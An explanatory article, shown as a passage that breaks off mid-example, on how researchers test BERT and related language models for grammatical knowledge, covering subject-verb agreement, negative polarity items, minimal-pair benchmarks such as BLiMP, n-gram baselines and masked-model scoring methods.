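# Testing BERT's grammar: subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items and function words

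## What BERT predicts and what the three grammatical tests ask

BERT is a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in text. Google researchers released it in 2018. They trained it mostly by hiding words in ordinary writing and having it predict them, and did not teach it grammar. Researchers have since tested whether it follows particular rules of English. They test whether it puts "are" rather than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", whether it accepts "any" and "ever" only where English speakers do, and whether it distinguishes small grammatical words such as "with" and "without". They usually compare the probabilities that the model gives to an acceptable and an unacceptable version of the same sentence.

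BERT is old by the field's standards, and its scores don't indicate what newer models can do. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a large model outperforms people on almost all the nested agreement sentences in one test, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement only as a control, because current models already handle it well. But much of what researchers know about grammar in language models comes from BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and nearly all current language models. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT together with its variants for 58%.

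### Filling in a hidden word

To test BERT on the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," a researcher replaces "are" with a special mask symbol, which leaves "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table." The model turns each item of this input into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the item and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller model with 12 layers and a larger one with 24. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all positions in the sentence. The vector at the blank therefore comes to depend on "keys" and "cabinet" to its left and "on the table" to its right.

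From the last vector at the blank, the model computes a score z for every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w | rest of the sentence) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, so the output is one probability for each entry, and these add up to 1. The agreement test uses only two of these probabilities. The model passes if "are" has a higher probability than "is". It may well give "were" a higher probability than either, but this doesn't affect the result.

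BERT is a masked language model, which means that it predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, is another. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the positions at random and trained the network to give more probability to the original words there. They put a mask symbol at 80% of these positions, put a random substitute at 10%, and left the original word at the other 10%. They did not mask every chosen position because the mask symbol would not appear in the tasks that people later adapted the model for. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text, and neither training task included labels for subjects, verbs or errors.

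Each entry in the vocabulary is a token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one. Common words have their own tokens, while the software splits rare words into several. The pieces aren't always meaningful. For example, GPT-3 receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). This complicates grammar tests, because each blank holds one token. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, had to discard test sentences with "swims" and "admires" because neither verb is a single token for BERT. These and similar gaps removed 23,368 of the 152,300 sentence pairs in one collection.

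Left-to-right language models such as GPT-2 instead predict each token only from the tokens before it, so in the example they predict the verb from "The keys to the cabinet" alone. This restriction keeps prediction from becoming trivial. If a network could use both sides of every word without masking, information about a word could leak back to its own position through the other vectors. Masking prevents this leak while keeping the context on the right.

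That extra context can make a test easier than it looks. In "The boys ___ students", the word "students" reveals the plural even to a model that ignores the subject. Goldberg therefore excluded "is" and "are" cases from the collections of naturally occurring sentences. GPT-BERT, a hybrid trained on both kinds of prediction, allows a more direct comparison. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) tests it on Romanian sentence pairs. When a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, the larger caption-trained version reaches 67.3% reading left to right and 79.1% with masking. When the score corrects for sentence length and word frequency, the figures are 77.5% and 79.4%. Two-sided context therefore helps there, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the scoring, and comparisons between BERT and a left-to-right model need care.

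### Agreement: finding the right noun

An English verb in the present tense changes form with the number of its subject (singular or plural), as in "the key is" and "the keys are". When the subject is a longer phrase, the verb agrees with its main noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", that noun is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the term "agreement attractor" for a noun like "cabinet" that comes between subject and verb and has the opposite number from the subject. People make mistakes with attractors too, and psychologists studied those errors long before anyone tested language models on such sentences.

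Which noun a verb agrees with depends on how the words group into phrases and clauses. Choosing the nearest noun or the first noun usually gives the right verb form, but neither rule always works. The first-noun rule gets the keys and the cabinet right but fails on "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the subject of "smiles" is the second noun. A rule based on a fixed distance also fails, since a writer can put any number of words between subject and verb. Linguists therefore treat agreement as evidence that speakers represent sentences hierarchically, as phrases within phrases, and a model's success on hard cases at least suggests that it does too.

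### "Any" and "ever": finding the licensor

The words "any" and "ever" are negative polarity items (NPIs), expressions that are acceptable only in environments that are in some sense negative. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, illustrate the rule with three sentences, where the asterisk marks an unacceptable one:

- Mary hasn't eaten any cookies.
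- *Mary has eaten any cookies.
- *Any cookies haven't been eaten.

The negation in the first sentence is the licensor, the element that makes "any" acceptable. The second sentence has no licensor. The third has one, but "any" is outside its scope, the part of the sentence that the licensor affects.

Scope depends on sentence structure as well as word order. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) contrasts "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" with "*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". In both, "no" comes before "ever". In the first, "no" is part of the main subject, and its scope includes the main verb phrase, which contains "ever". In the second, "no" is inside the relative clause, and its scope ends there. A model that only checked for a negative word earlier in the sentence would accept both.

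Like negation, "only", "rarely", "if", questions and superlatives license NPIs, and linguists have looked for what these licensors share. A popular answer is that NPIs need a downward-entailing environment, which is an environment F where F(B) entails F(A) whenever A is a subset of B. For example, everyone who has been to Paris has been to France, so "I haven't been to France" entails "I haven't been to Paris". "I have been to France" does not entail "I have been to Paris", so the affirmative sentence is not a downward-entailing environment.

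Under this definition, a word like "every" can license an NPI in one part of a sentence but not in another, because the entailments differ. "Every student who visited France was happy" entails "Every student who visited Paris was happy", and "any" is acceptable in that position: "Every student who visited any museums was happy." But "Every student visited France" does not entail "Every student visited Paris", and "*Every student visited any museums" is unacceptable.

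Warstadt and colleagues note that this account does not cover questions or the scope of "only", and that no theory is generally accepted as explaining all licensing environments. A rival account links NPIs to nonveridical environments, which do not imply that the statement inside them is true. For example, "Did Mary leave?" does not imply that Mary left.

### Function words: small words in everyone's company

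Function words are the grammatical words of a language, such as articles, prepositions, conjunctions, and words like "not", "only" and "every". Nouns, main verbs and adjectives are content words. Function words connect the parts of a sentence, and changing a single one can change the grammar of what follows. For example, the next verb must agree with "toys" after "The toys of the boy", but with "boy" after "The toys that the boy".

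A language model can learn what a word does only from the surrounding text. This text helps a lot with content words, because words with similar meanings appear in similar places. "Cabinet", for example, appears near drawers, kitchens and ministers. Function words are harder to learn this way. "The" appears next to almost any noun. "With" and "without" are harder still, because they fit the same blanks ("She drinks her coffee ___ sugar") but have opposite meanings. They change what the sentence implies, and the neighbouring words may give no sign of the difference. Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) observed in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* that methods which derive meaning from context were not yet thought to model function words well.

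Their examples also show that function-word tests often test meaning. "I talked about who I live" is wrong because the missing element has to be a place, and "who" refers to a person. They consider "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" syntactically well formed; it sounds odd because "but" signals a contrast and the sentence doesn't contain one. Agreement doesn't depend on meaning in this way, since "The cabinets sings" is wrong whether or not cabinets can sing.

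### Why overall prediction scores were not enough

Before these tests, the standard way to rate a language model was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the words of unseen text. A lower score is better. Marvin and Linzen objected that fixed phrases, topic, plausibility and syntax all affect this one number. Most sentences are grammatically simple and most words are predictable from their close neighbours, so perplexity depends mainly on how well the model predicts which words occur together.

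Subject-verb agreement is usually easy to predict. Linzen and colleagues trained networks to predict the number of the coming verb in Wikipedia sentences. Some networks saw only the nouns, in order, and still got about 95% of cases right. But when the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, these networks were wrong 40% to 46% of the time, compared with about 6% for a network that saw all the words. This difference would barely have shown up in a test on a random sample of text.

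BERT was also of interest because it is a transformer, whereas the networks in the early agreement studies were recurrent, mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. A transformer has direct access to every word in its context and receives word order only as position information added to the vectors. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, compared the two designs on agreement and found the LSTM slightly but consistently better, with a lead that grew with the number of attractors. They concluded that recurrence mattered for modeling hierarchical structure.

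Marvin and Linzen cited this comparison as a case where perplexity misleads, saying that the attention-based model was slightly ahead on perplexity and far behind on agreement. But Tran and colleagues reported that the LSTM had the better perplexity too, 67.06 against 69.14. The general objection to relying on perplexity still holds, because one cannot tell from a two-point gap in an average that the errors involve attractors. Goldberg expected BERT to fail where LSTMs had succeeded, and wrote that the results were a surprise.

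### What a preference between two sentences can show

The alternative to an average is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not, such as "The author laughs" and "*The author laugh". A model "prefers" the sentence to which it assigns the higher probability. One such preference proves little, because "laughs" may simply be the commoner word. The argument rests on many pairs, chosen so that the shortcuts give different answers. This is how three simple strategies would complete some openings adapted from Marvin and Linzen:

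| Opening | Correct verb | Nearest noun | First noun | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parent | smiles | smiles | smiles | smiles |
| The farmer near the parents | smiles | smile | smiles | smiles |
| The farmers near the parent | smile | smiles | smile | smiles |
| The farmers near the parents | smile | smile | smile | smiles |
| The bankers knew the officer | smiles | smiles | smile | smiles |

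Each shortcut fails on at least one of these patterns. A model that chooses correctly across all of them, with many different nouns and verbs, behaves as if it follows the agreement rule. The table also shows why an overall percentage can overstate a model's ability. The nearest-noun strategy scores 50% on the four farmer sentences, but it is always right where the nouns match and always wrong where they conflict.

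A more basic worry is that probability and grammaticality are different things. A grammatical sentence can be wildly improbable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple model of where text comes from. A writer has a message m in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with some small probability ε. Under their assumptions the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are roughly

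log P(acceptable) ≈ log P(m)
log P(unacceptable) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A is roughly constant across pairs and reflects how many errors were possible and how likely the neighbouring messages are. Subtract the second line from the first and the message drops out. What remains depends on the error.

If the two sentences suggest different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel out, and the comparison can make a model look less grammatical than it is. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "*The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A model that ranks "*He went to the store herself" above "Cordelia went to the store herself" may likewise do so because the name is rare.

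Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own. They argue that if probability reflected grammar, acceptable sentences should fall above some threshold and unacceptable ones below it. Hu and colleagues found no good threshold when they pooled the sentences from several English collections. Neither GPT-2 nor the much larger Llama-3-70B separated good sentences from bad with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same models chose the acceptable sentence in a matched pair about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues explain the lack of a threshold by arguing that a sentence's message affects its probability far more than an error does. That seems a good answer to the demand for a threshold, but it doesn't address Leivada and colleagues' other point, that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one.

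Both models in that study process text from left to right. BERT does not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, but the same reasoning applies fairly well to a single blank, where the two candidates share the same context.

### Behaviour, encoding and use

If BERT passes by reliably putting "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", that tells us only about its behaviour. Millière distinguishes two further kinds of studies, both of what happens inside the network.

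Probing studies test what information a model's internal vectors encode. A researcher records the vectors for many sentences and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors probably carry that information, though a powerful probe can learn the task by itself from incidental patterns. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

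A model's vectors can also contain information that has little effect on its predictions. Elazar and colleagues erased particular grammatical properties from a model's vectors and measured how much its predictions worsened. As Millière recounts, a property that a probe could read easily did not always matter much to the output. The review by Graichen and colleagues suggests the same. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. The probing results differed little between grammatical phenomena, although the models' behaviour differed clearly.

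To show that the model uses the subject's number when choosing a verb, a researcher has to intervene by changing the part of the vector that carries the number while leaving the sentence unchanged. If the model's preference then moves from "are" to "is", the information contributes to the choice. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the studies in their review used any intervention.

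## How pairs of test sentences are built

Whether researchers study a model's choices or its internal vectors, they need sentences that separate the grammatical rule from the shortcuts, and ordinary text contains few of these. They have therefore changed the verbs in real sentences, replaced words in real sentences with random ones, generated sentences from templates, and written programs that extract pairs from parsed corpora. The method affects what a model's score means.

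### Changing the verb in a real sentence

Linzen and colleagues built their agreement test from Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 50 words that had a present-tense verb, and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. To make the wrong version, they swapped the verb for its other form, so that "writes" became "write". They took the writer's own verb as correct, so they didn't need to work out which noun was the subject. This gave them about 1.35 million items, and they set aside 90% for testing so that the test set would include rare constructions.

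These sentences come from text that people wrote, and the two versions of each differ only in the verb. However, the researcher controls nothing else about the sentences, and few of them contain attractors. Linzen and colleagues needed an automatic parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, to count the attractors. Marvin and Linzen point out that parsers make more mistakes on complicated constructions, which are the most useful ones for testing grammar.

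Some of the altered sentences are still grammatical in some dialects, where a collective noun such as "group" can take either verb form. Meaning can also reveal the correct verb. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", only people can eat, so a model could match "people" with "eat" without identifying the subject by its grammatical role.

### Filling a real sentence with random words

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tried to stop meaning from helping in this way. They automatically searched treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotations, for constructions in which two words always agreed in number and had at least three words between them. Their program then replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and form, such as one plural noun with another, and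 left the function words in place.

Nonce sentences are grammatical but meaningless versions of original sentences. One original begins "It presents the case for marriage equality and states", and a nonce version of it begins "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passes if it prefers "finds" to "find" after "and".

Two very simple strategies do much worse on the nonce sentences than on the English originals, which shows that the replacement worked. Always choosing the verb form that is more common in the training text gives 65.9% accuracy on the originals but 42.5% on the nonce sentences. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of word sequences, falls from 63.4% to 43.4%.

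The method has drawbacks, though. The English treebank yielded only 41 suitable originals, from two constructions, so each one accounts for more than two percentage points of the score. Random replacement can also give a verb an object it can't take, and "stays the shuttle" is arguably ungrammatical as well as nonsensical. Italian speakers also did worse on nonce sentences, choosing the right form in 88.4% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the originals. A model that does somewhat worse on nonce sentences may therefore still have learned the rule.

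### Generating sentences from a template

Marvin and Linzen wanted more hard sentences than a small treebank could supply, so they wrote a small grammar for each construction. The one for simple agreement looks like this, where D is a determiner, MS a main subject and MV a main verb:

- Simple agreement → D MS MV
- D → the
- MS → author, pilot, …
- MV → laughs, smiles, …

A program expands the top line in every possible way and gives each sentence a partner with the wrong verb form. Two nouns and two verbs produce four pairs:

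- The author laughs. / *The author laugh.
- The author smiles. / *The author smile.
- The pilot laughs. / *The pilot laugh.
- The pilot smiles. / *The pilot smile.

The full lists have ten nouns, each in the singular and the plural, and seven verbs or phrases such as "is tall". That makes 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 pairs. Templates with a second noun produce many more, and those with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb produce 22,400.

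Marvin and Linzen say the whole set has about 350,000 pairs, but the counts in their results add up to 337,072 sentences, which would be about 169,000 pairs. The lower figure is probably right, since it is consistent with the 152,300 pairs that Goldberg started from when he tested BERT on the agreement and reflexive-pronoun parts of the set.

Templates let researchers include every combination of singular and plural and put an attractor wherever they want. Researchers can also use them to test rules that involve more than a verb ending, such as those for NPIs. Marvin and Linzen kept separate word lists for people and things to avoid sentences like "the apple laughs". But their vocabulary has fewer than 200 items, and all the sentences from one template share a structure, so their 22,400 pairs are much weaker evidence than 22,400 different sentences would be.

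### Extracting pairs from parsed corpora

Someone has to write new templates for every language. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, January 2026) went back to real sentences, from which a four-step program produced 128,321 pairs in 101 languages.

1. It searches Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks with a shared annotation scheme, for nouns that are the subject of a verb. It skips risky cases, such as sentences with typos and subjects joined by "and".
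2. It checks whether the language really requires agreement. For each value x, such as "plural", it estimates P(verb is x | subject is x, word order) from the treebank and drops the pattern if a statistical test puts this probability below 0.9.
3. It looks up the verb's other form in the treebanks or in UniMorph, a database of word forms, and makes the error: "The boy walks" becomes "*The boy walk".
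4. It keeps at most 100 pairs of each type and favours rarer features, such as attractors, when it chooses them. This step cut 1.4 million pairs to the final number.

Without the check in step 2, a program could create "errors" that are grammatical sentences. In Dutch, a plural subject before the verb takes a plural verb 98.9% of the time, but in Turkish it does so only 16.1% of the time, because speakers can leave the plural off the verb. A Turkish test that counted the singular verb as an error would penalize a model for correctly accepting it. Singular subjects in Turkish almost always take singular verbs, so the program can still use singular subjects.

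So far the method covers only agreement, in number, person and gender. Indo-European languages are heavily overrepresented, and for 14 of the 101 languages the counts were too low to confirm that agreement is obligatory. With so many languages, Jumelet and colleagues could only spot-check the pairs and did not have native speakers judge all of them.

### BLiMP, the standard suite

The standard collection for English is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) describe in *BLiMP*. It has 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 groups that include agreement, NPIs, quantifiers and the formation of questions. These are two of its pairs:

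- These casseroles disgust Kayla. / *These casseroles disgusts Kayla.
- The truck has clearly tipped over. / *The truck has ever tipped over.

BLiMP also uses templates, but looser ones. Its vocabulary has more than 3,000 items, each labeled for grammar and meaning. A script can pick any verb that suits the template, then generate the subject and objects the verb needs. The two sentences in a pair must have the same length, counted in vocabulary items, and can differ in at most one item. These rules keep the comparison controlled but exclude some grammar. Ellipsis, for example, normally shortens a sentence, so BLiMP covers only a few special cases of it.

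To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people choose the more acceptable sentence in five pairs from each paradigm. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, while individual judgments agreed 88.6% of the time. A majority vote cancels out one person's slips and odd preferences, so the individual rate is the fairer comparison for a single model. Warstadt and colleagues kept a paradigm only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and they rejected two paradigms on this basis. Since the judges saw only 335 of the 67,000 pairs, the check is better evidence about the templates than about any particular sentence.

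### A pair that people get right and models get wrong

A pair can pass such a check easily and still be a bad test. Marvin and Linzen included "No students have ever lived here" and "*Most students have ever lived here". "No" licenses "ever" and "most" doesn't, and people almost always chose correctly on pairs like this one. The models did worse than a coin toss:

| Type of pair | 5-gram | LSTM | People |
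|---|---|---|---|
| No students have ever lived here. / *Most students have ever lived here. | 6% | 40% | 98% |
| No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous. / *The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous. | 60% | 41% | 81% |

The reason becomes clear when one splits the difference between the two sentence scores into two parts:

log P(No students have ever lived here) − log P(Most students have ever lived here)
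= [log P(No students) − log P(Most students)]
+ [log P(have ever lived here | No students) − log P(have ever lived here | Most students)]

The top bracket compares the openings and has nothing to do with NPIs. The licensing rule can affect only the bottom bracket.

When a 5-gram model hasn't seen a sequence, it falls back on shorter ones. If it falls back as far as pairs of words, "have ever lived here" has the same probability after "no students" as after "most students", so the model picks the sentence with the more common opening. Marvin and Linzen infer that this happened, with "most students" presumably more common than "no students".

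The LSTM's 40% is also misleading. Its word-by-word probabilities suggest that it distinguished the two sentences at "ever", but not strongly enough to outweigh the difference at the start. Comparing only the bottom bracket would have been a fairer test of how it handles "ever".

In the longer pair, word frequency helps a model pick the grammatical sentence. The 5-gram model can't connect "no" with "ever" across the relative clause, but it still scores 60% because "that the" is more common than "that no". Marvin and Linzen concede that this made their NPI pairs "less successful" than their agreement pairs. Both sentences in BLiMP's pair about the truck open the same way, but one has "clearly" where the other has "ever", and these words also differ in frequency.

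### What n-gram baselines reveal

An n-gram model uses only the frequencies of short word sequences, so its score is a useful check on the test itself. A high score means that a model could pass without using sentence structure. A score far below 50%, like the 6% above, means that these frequencies favour the wrong answer, and a better model may fail for the same reason.

Warstadt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 3.1 billion tokens of English, and it scored 61.2% on BLiMP overall. They concluded that local word sequences are probably not enough to solve BLiMP. Accuracy ranged from 36.9% on ellipsis to 79.5% on irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken".

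A low n-gram score doesn't rule out every shortcut. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) examined BLiMP's six paradigms for subject-verb agreement. In four of them the subject is next to the verb, so a model that knows only pairs of adjacent words could do well. The other two contain distracting nouns, and the 5-gram model scores far below chance on them. But the subject is always the first noun, so a model could get a perfect score by making the verb agree with that noun.

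They then wrote a simple rule of this kind for each of the 67 paradigms. The rules use word order and particular words or endings, never sentence structure, and they average 84.35%. A BLiMP score in the eighties is therefore weak evidence of structural knowledge on its own. The result doesn't show that any language model uses such rules, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that it does. They knew the paradigms when they wrote the rules, whereas a model has to learn from ordinary text.

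*BLiMPPI* (2026) presents minimal pairs for polarity items in several languages and reports results for 14 models. Of all the factors examined, whether an n-gram model could solve a pair best predicted how the 14 models did. *BLiMPPI* recommends n-gram baselines as standard practice.

### The case against template sentences

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that a paradigm built from templates contains a thousand pairs but little variety of structure, so success on it may not carry over to other sentences that follow the same rule. They also object that templates can produce very odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" in BLiMP.

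Warstadt and colleagues admit that their script sometimes generates implausible sentences. They argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammar. Hu and colleagues' model also relies on the two sentences being equally plausible, which is less dependable when the changed word also changes the meaning, as in BLiMP's "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "*Rose wasn't boasting Mark".

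Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also doubt that the effects of implausibility and ungrammaticality simply add together. They cite work by Sprouse and colleagues in which implausible content affected people's judgments even when they only had to choose between two sentences. If the same is true of models, implausible content could make a grammatical contrast harder to detect even when both sentences are equally implausible. The concern seems reasonable, but they don't measure how much this changes BLiMP scores.

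Some researchers prefer test sentences from the linguistics literature and suggest using the LI-Adger dataset. It covers 519 sentence types from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook, with eight plausible, hand-written examples of each. People rated the sentences on a scale, so researchers can also compare sentences from different pairs. However, the dataset is much smaller than BLiMP and has no labels for grammatical phenomena.

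Simple baselines can do well on it too. With a correction for sentence length and word frequency, a trigram model, which looks back only two words, did about as well on it as BabyBERTa, a small relative of RoBERTa trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. The trigram model was trained on 100 million words, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but it still shows that tests with better sentences need a baseline.

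### How the suites of 2025 and 2026 respond

*TatBLiMP* (2026), a suite for Tatar, surveys the newer collections and concludes that the methods for building them trade off scale, coverage and quality. Some developers have abandoned templates. *UrBLiMP* (2025), for example, uses altered versions of real Urdu sentences from a treebank and a large web corpus. Others have kept templates but control the choice of words more closely. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) contains new versions of all 67 BLiMP paradigms, with nouns, verbs and adjectives drawn from three frequency ranges, so researchers can test whether a model still handles the grammar when the words are rare. Its sentence structures are the same as BLiMP's, so it doesn't address the complaint about variety.

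Developers have also put more work into checking their test items. For *CxMP* (2026), a test of English constructions, 168 people judged 896 generated items, with three judgments on each. The majority agreed with the answer key on 96.65% of the items, about the same as for BLiMP. But the figure was only 67.86% for one construction, the conative (as in "kicked at the ball"), which shows that the average over a whole suite can easily hide a template that doesn't work.

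*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns against having language models check the pairs, even though this would be much cheaper. If the model that checks the pairs rates sentences the same way as the model being tested, the checking removes pairs that the tested model would have failed.

The Romanian suite *BLiMP-RO* combines several of these responses. Linguists wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 phenomena, and at least 50 native speakers judged every pair. Removing flawed pairs left 493. On those with a clear grammatical contrast, people chose the intended sentence in 96% of trials. The team then used Claude Opus 5.5 to generate 6,000 more pairs, had two or three people judge them, and kept the 5,942 on which the judges fully agreed. Word trigram models score between 55% and 62% on the hand-written pairs, so local word sequences give a model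 little help in choosing the right sentence.

Comparing the two parts of *BLiMP-RO* also gives a rough check on machine-written sentences. All four pretrained models in the study score 3 to 9 percentage points higher on the generated pairs than on the hand-written ones. The small models trained from scratch show no consistent gain. Requiring judges to agree may have removed the harder pairs, or Claude may write sentences that are easy for other large models to predict. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

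## How a masked model is made to choose between two sentences

A left-to-right model gives each sentence in a pair a probability, so a researcher only has to check which is higher. BERT gives probabilities for hidden words, so researchers either hide the one word that differs and check which version gets the higher probability, or hide every word in turn and add up the log probabilities for each sentence.

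### Masking the verb

Goldberg used the first method, called a cloze test. In one of Marvin and Linzen's pairs, the acceptable sentence is "The game that the guard hates is bad", and the unacceptable one has "are" instead of "is".

Goldberg gave BERT "the game that the guard hates ___ bad" and compared the scores for "is" and "are" at the blank. BERT passes if "is" scores higher. One run of the model is enough, because both verbs compete for the same blank. Goldberg compared the raw scores z instead of the probabilities, which gives the same result because the two probabilities have the same denominator:

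log P(is | rest) − log P(are | rest) = z_is − z_are

The two sentences must differ in only one word. Goldberg left out all of Marvin and Linzen's NPI pairs on the grounds that their sentences differ in two positions. That is true of the pair about authors and security guards, where "no" and "the" change places. But "No students have ever lived here" and "*Most students have ever lived here" differ only in the first word, so Goldberg could have tested that pair by masking the first word.

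Both candidates must also be single tokens. Goldberg excluded 23,368 pairs, about 15% of the total, because they didn't meet this requirement. He kept every reflexive-pronoun pair but lost 29% of the pairs that test a verb inside an object relative clause, such as "hates" in the example above. He also dropped 680 Wikipedia sentences and 28 nonce pairs. The excluded verbs include "redirects", "inhabit" and "tosses". His results therefore apply only to verbs common enough for both forms to have their own token.

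### Hints after the blank

The words after the blank can show whether the missing verb is singular or plural, as "students" does in "The boys ___ students". Goldberg left out cases with "is" and "are" for this reason, and BERT's results were generally a bit higher when he included them. He did keep "is" and "are" in Marvin and Linzen's sentences, where the next word is an adjective like "bad", which has the same form in the singular and the plural.

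Later words can also help through their meaning. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs". BERT scored this sentence higher than the version with "has", while GPT-2 did the opposite. GPT-2 predicts the verb only from the words before it, which end in a singular name. BERT can also use "resembled those photographs", and pamphlets are more likely than Churchill to resemble photographs.

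Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. People who judge a written sentence can read all of it too. But a cloze test shows only that BERT can restore the right verb to an otherwise complete sentence, not that it could choose the verb from the subject alone.

One check is to mask everything to the right of the word as well. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) tried this on BLiMP in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. The smaller BERT's accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 84.7% under their preferred method. Lost hints can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because BERT's training hid only scattered tokens, and a sentence with its entire second half missing is unlike anything it was trained on. The smaller RoBERTa's accuracy fell much less, from 86.7% to 79.3%.

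### Scoring every word in turn

Salazar and colleagues wanted a score for whole sentences, which would also work for pairs that differ in several words. They used the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). For a sentence W with tokens w_1 to w_n, it is

PLL(W) = Σ_t log P(w_t | all the other tokens)

To score a sentence, researchers make one copy of it for each token and mask a different token in each copy. They run the model on every copy and add up the log probabilities it assigns to the masked tokens. The sentence with the higher total counts as the model's choice. A 12-token sentence needs 12 runs, which a computer can do in parallel.

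Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference from an ordinary sentence score with the two-word text "San Francisco":

| Model | "San" | "Francisco" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (log probability) | −7.749 | −0.944 | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa (PLL) | −0.006 | −1.000 | −1.006 |

GPT-2 and RoBERTa both give "Francisco" a probability of a little under 40% when "San" comes before it. But GPT-2 gives "San" only about 0.04%, because it has to predict the word without any context. RoBERTa predicts "San" with "Francisco" as context and gives it more than 99%.

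PLL therefore depends much less than a left-to-right score on how common the opening words are. With "No students have ever lived here", a left-to-right model's preference can come from the frequency of "no students" and "most students". In PLL, the model predicts "no" from a context that contains "ever", so the licensing rule can affect the probability of "no" as well. On BLiMP as a whole, Salazar and colleagues report 84.2% for the smaller BERT and 86.5% for the larger RoBERTa, against 82.6% for GPT-2.

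For a pair that differs in one word, PLL includes the cloze comparison and adds to it:

PLL(… is bad) − PLL(… are bad)
= [log P(is | rest) − log P(are | rest)]
+ Σ over the other tokens of [log P(token | rest, with "is") − log P(token | rest, with "are")]

The first bracket is Goldberg's test. The sum below it measures how much easier the other words are to predict when the verb is "is" rather than "are". "Game" should be easier to predict with "is", since "are" takes a plural subject. But the verb can also shift the predictions for "guard" or "bad", for reasons that may have little to do with agreement, so the two methods can disagree about the same pair.

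### Why PLL is not the probability of a sentence

If −1.006 were a true log probability, about 37% of all two-word texts would be "San Francisco". The ordinary calculation multiplies P(San) by P(Francisco | San). PLL replaces the first factor with P(San | Francisco), so the score includes the link between the words twice and leaves out how rare the phrase is.

Suppose a language has only two sentences, "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles", each with a probability of 1/2. Each word determines the other word in its sentence, so every masked prediction has a probability of 1 and both sentences have a PLL of 0. Converted back to probabilities, these scores add up to 2, when they should add up to 1.

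Dividing each score by the total over all sentences of the same length would make the scores add up to 1. This wouldn't change which of two equally long sentences scores higher, as Salazar and colleagues point out, but the result can be a poor model of language. In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) built such distributions for pairs of adjacent words. On one collection of short English sentences, the smaller BERT had a perplexity of 126 with this method. Masking both words and treating them as independent gave 75, and a distribution fitted to match BERT's predictions as closely as possible gave 22. The multiplied scores beat the independence method in some other settings, but the fitted distribution beat both in every setting with adjacent words.

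A further problem is that a masked model's predictions need not fit together at all. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy case with two words, each of which is "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives these estimates:

- P(second is yes) = 0.9 and P(first is yes | second is yes) = 0.9
- P(first is yes) = 0.1 and P(second is yes | first is yes) = 0.1

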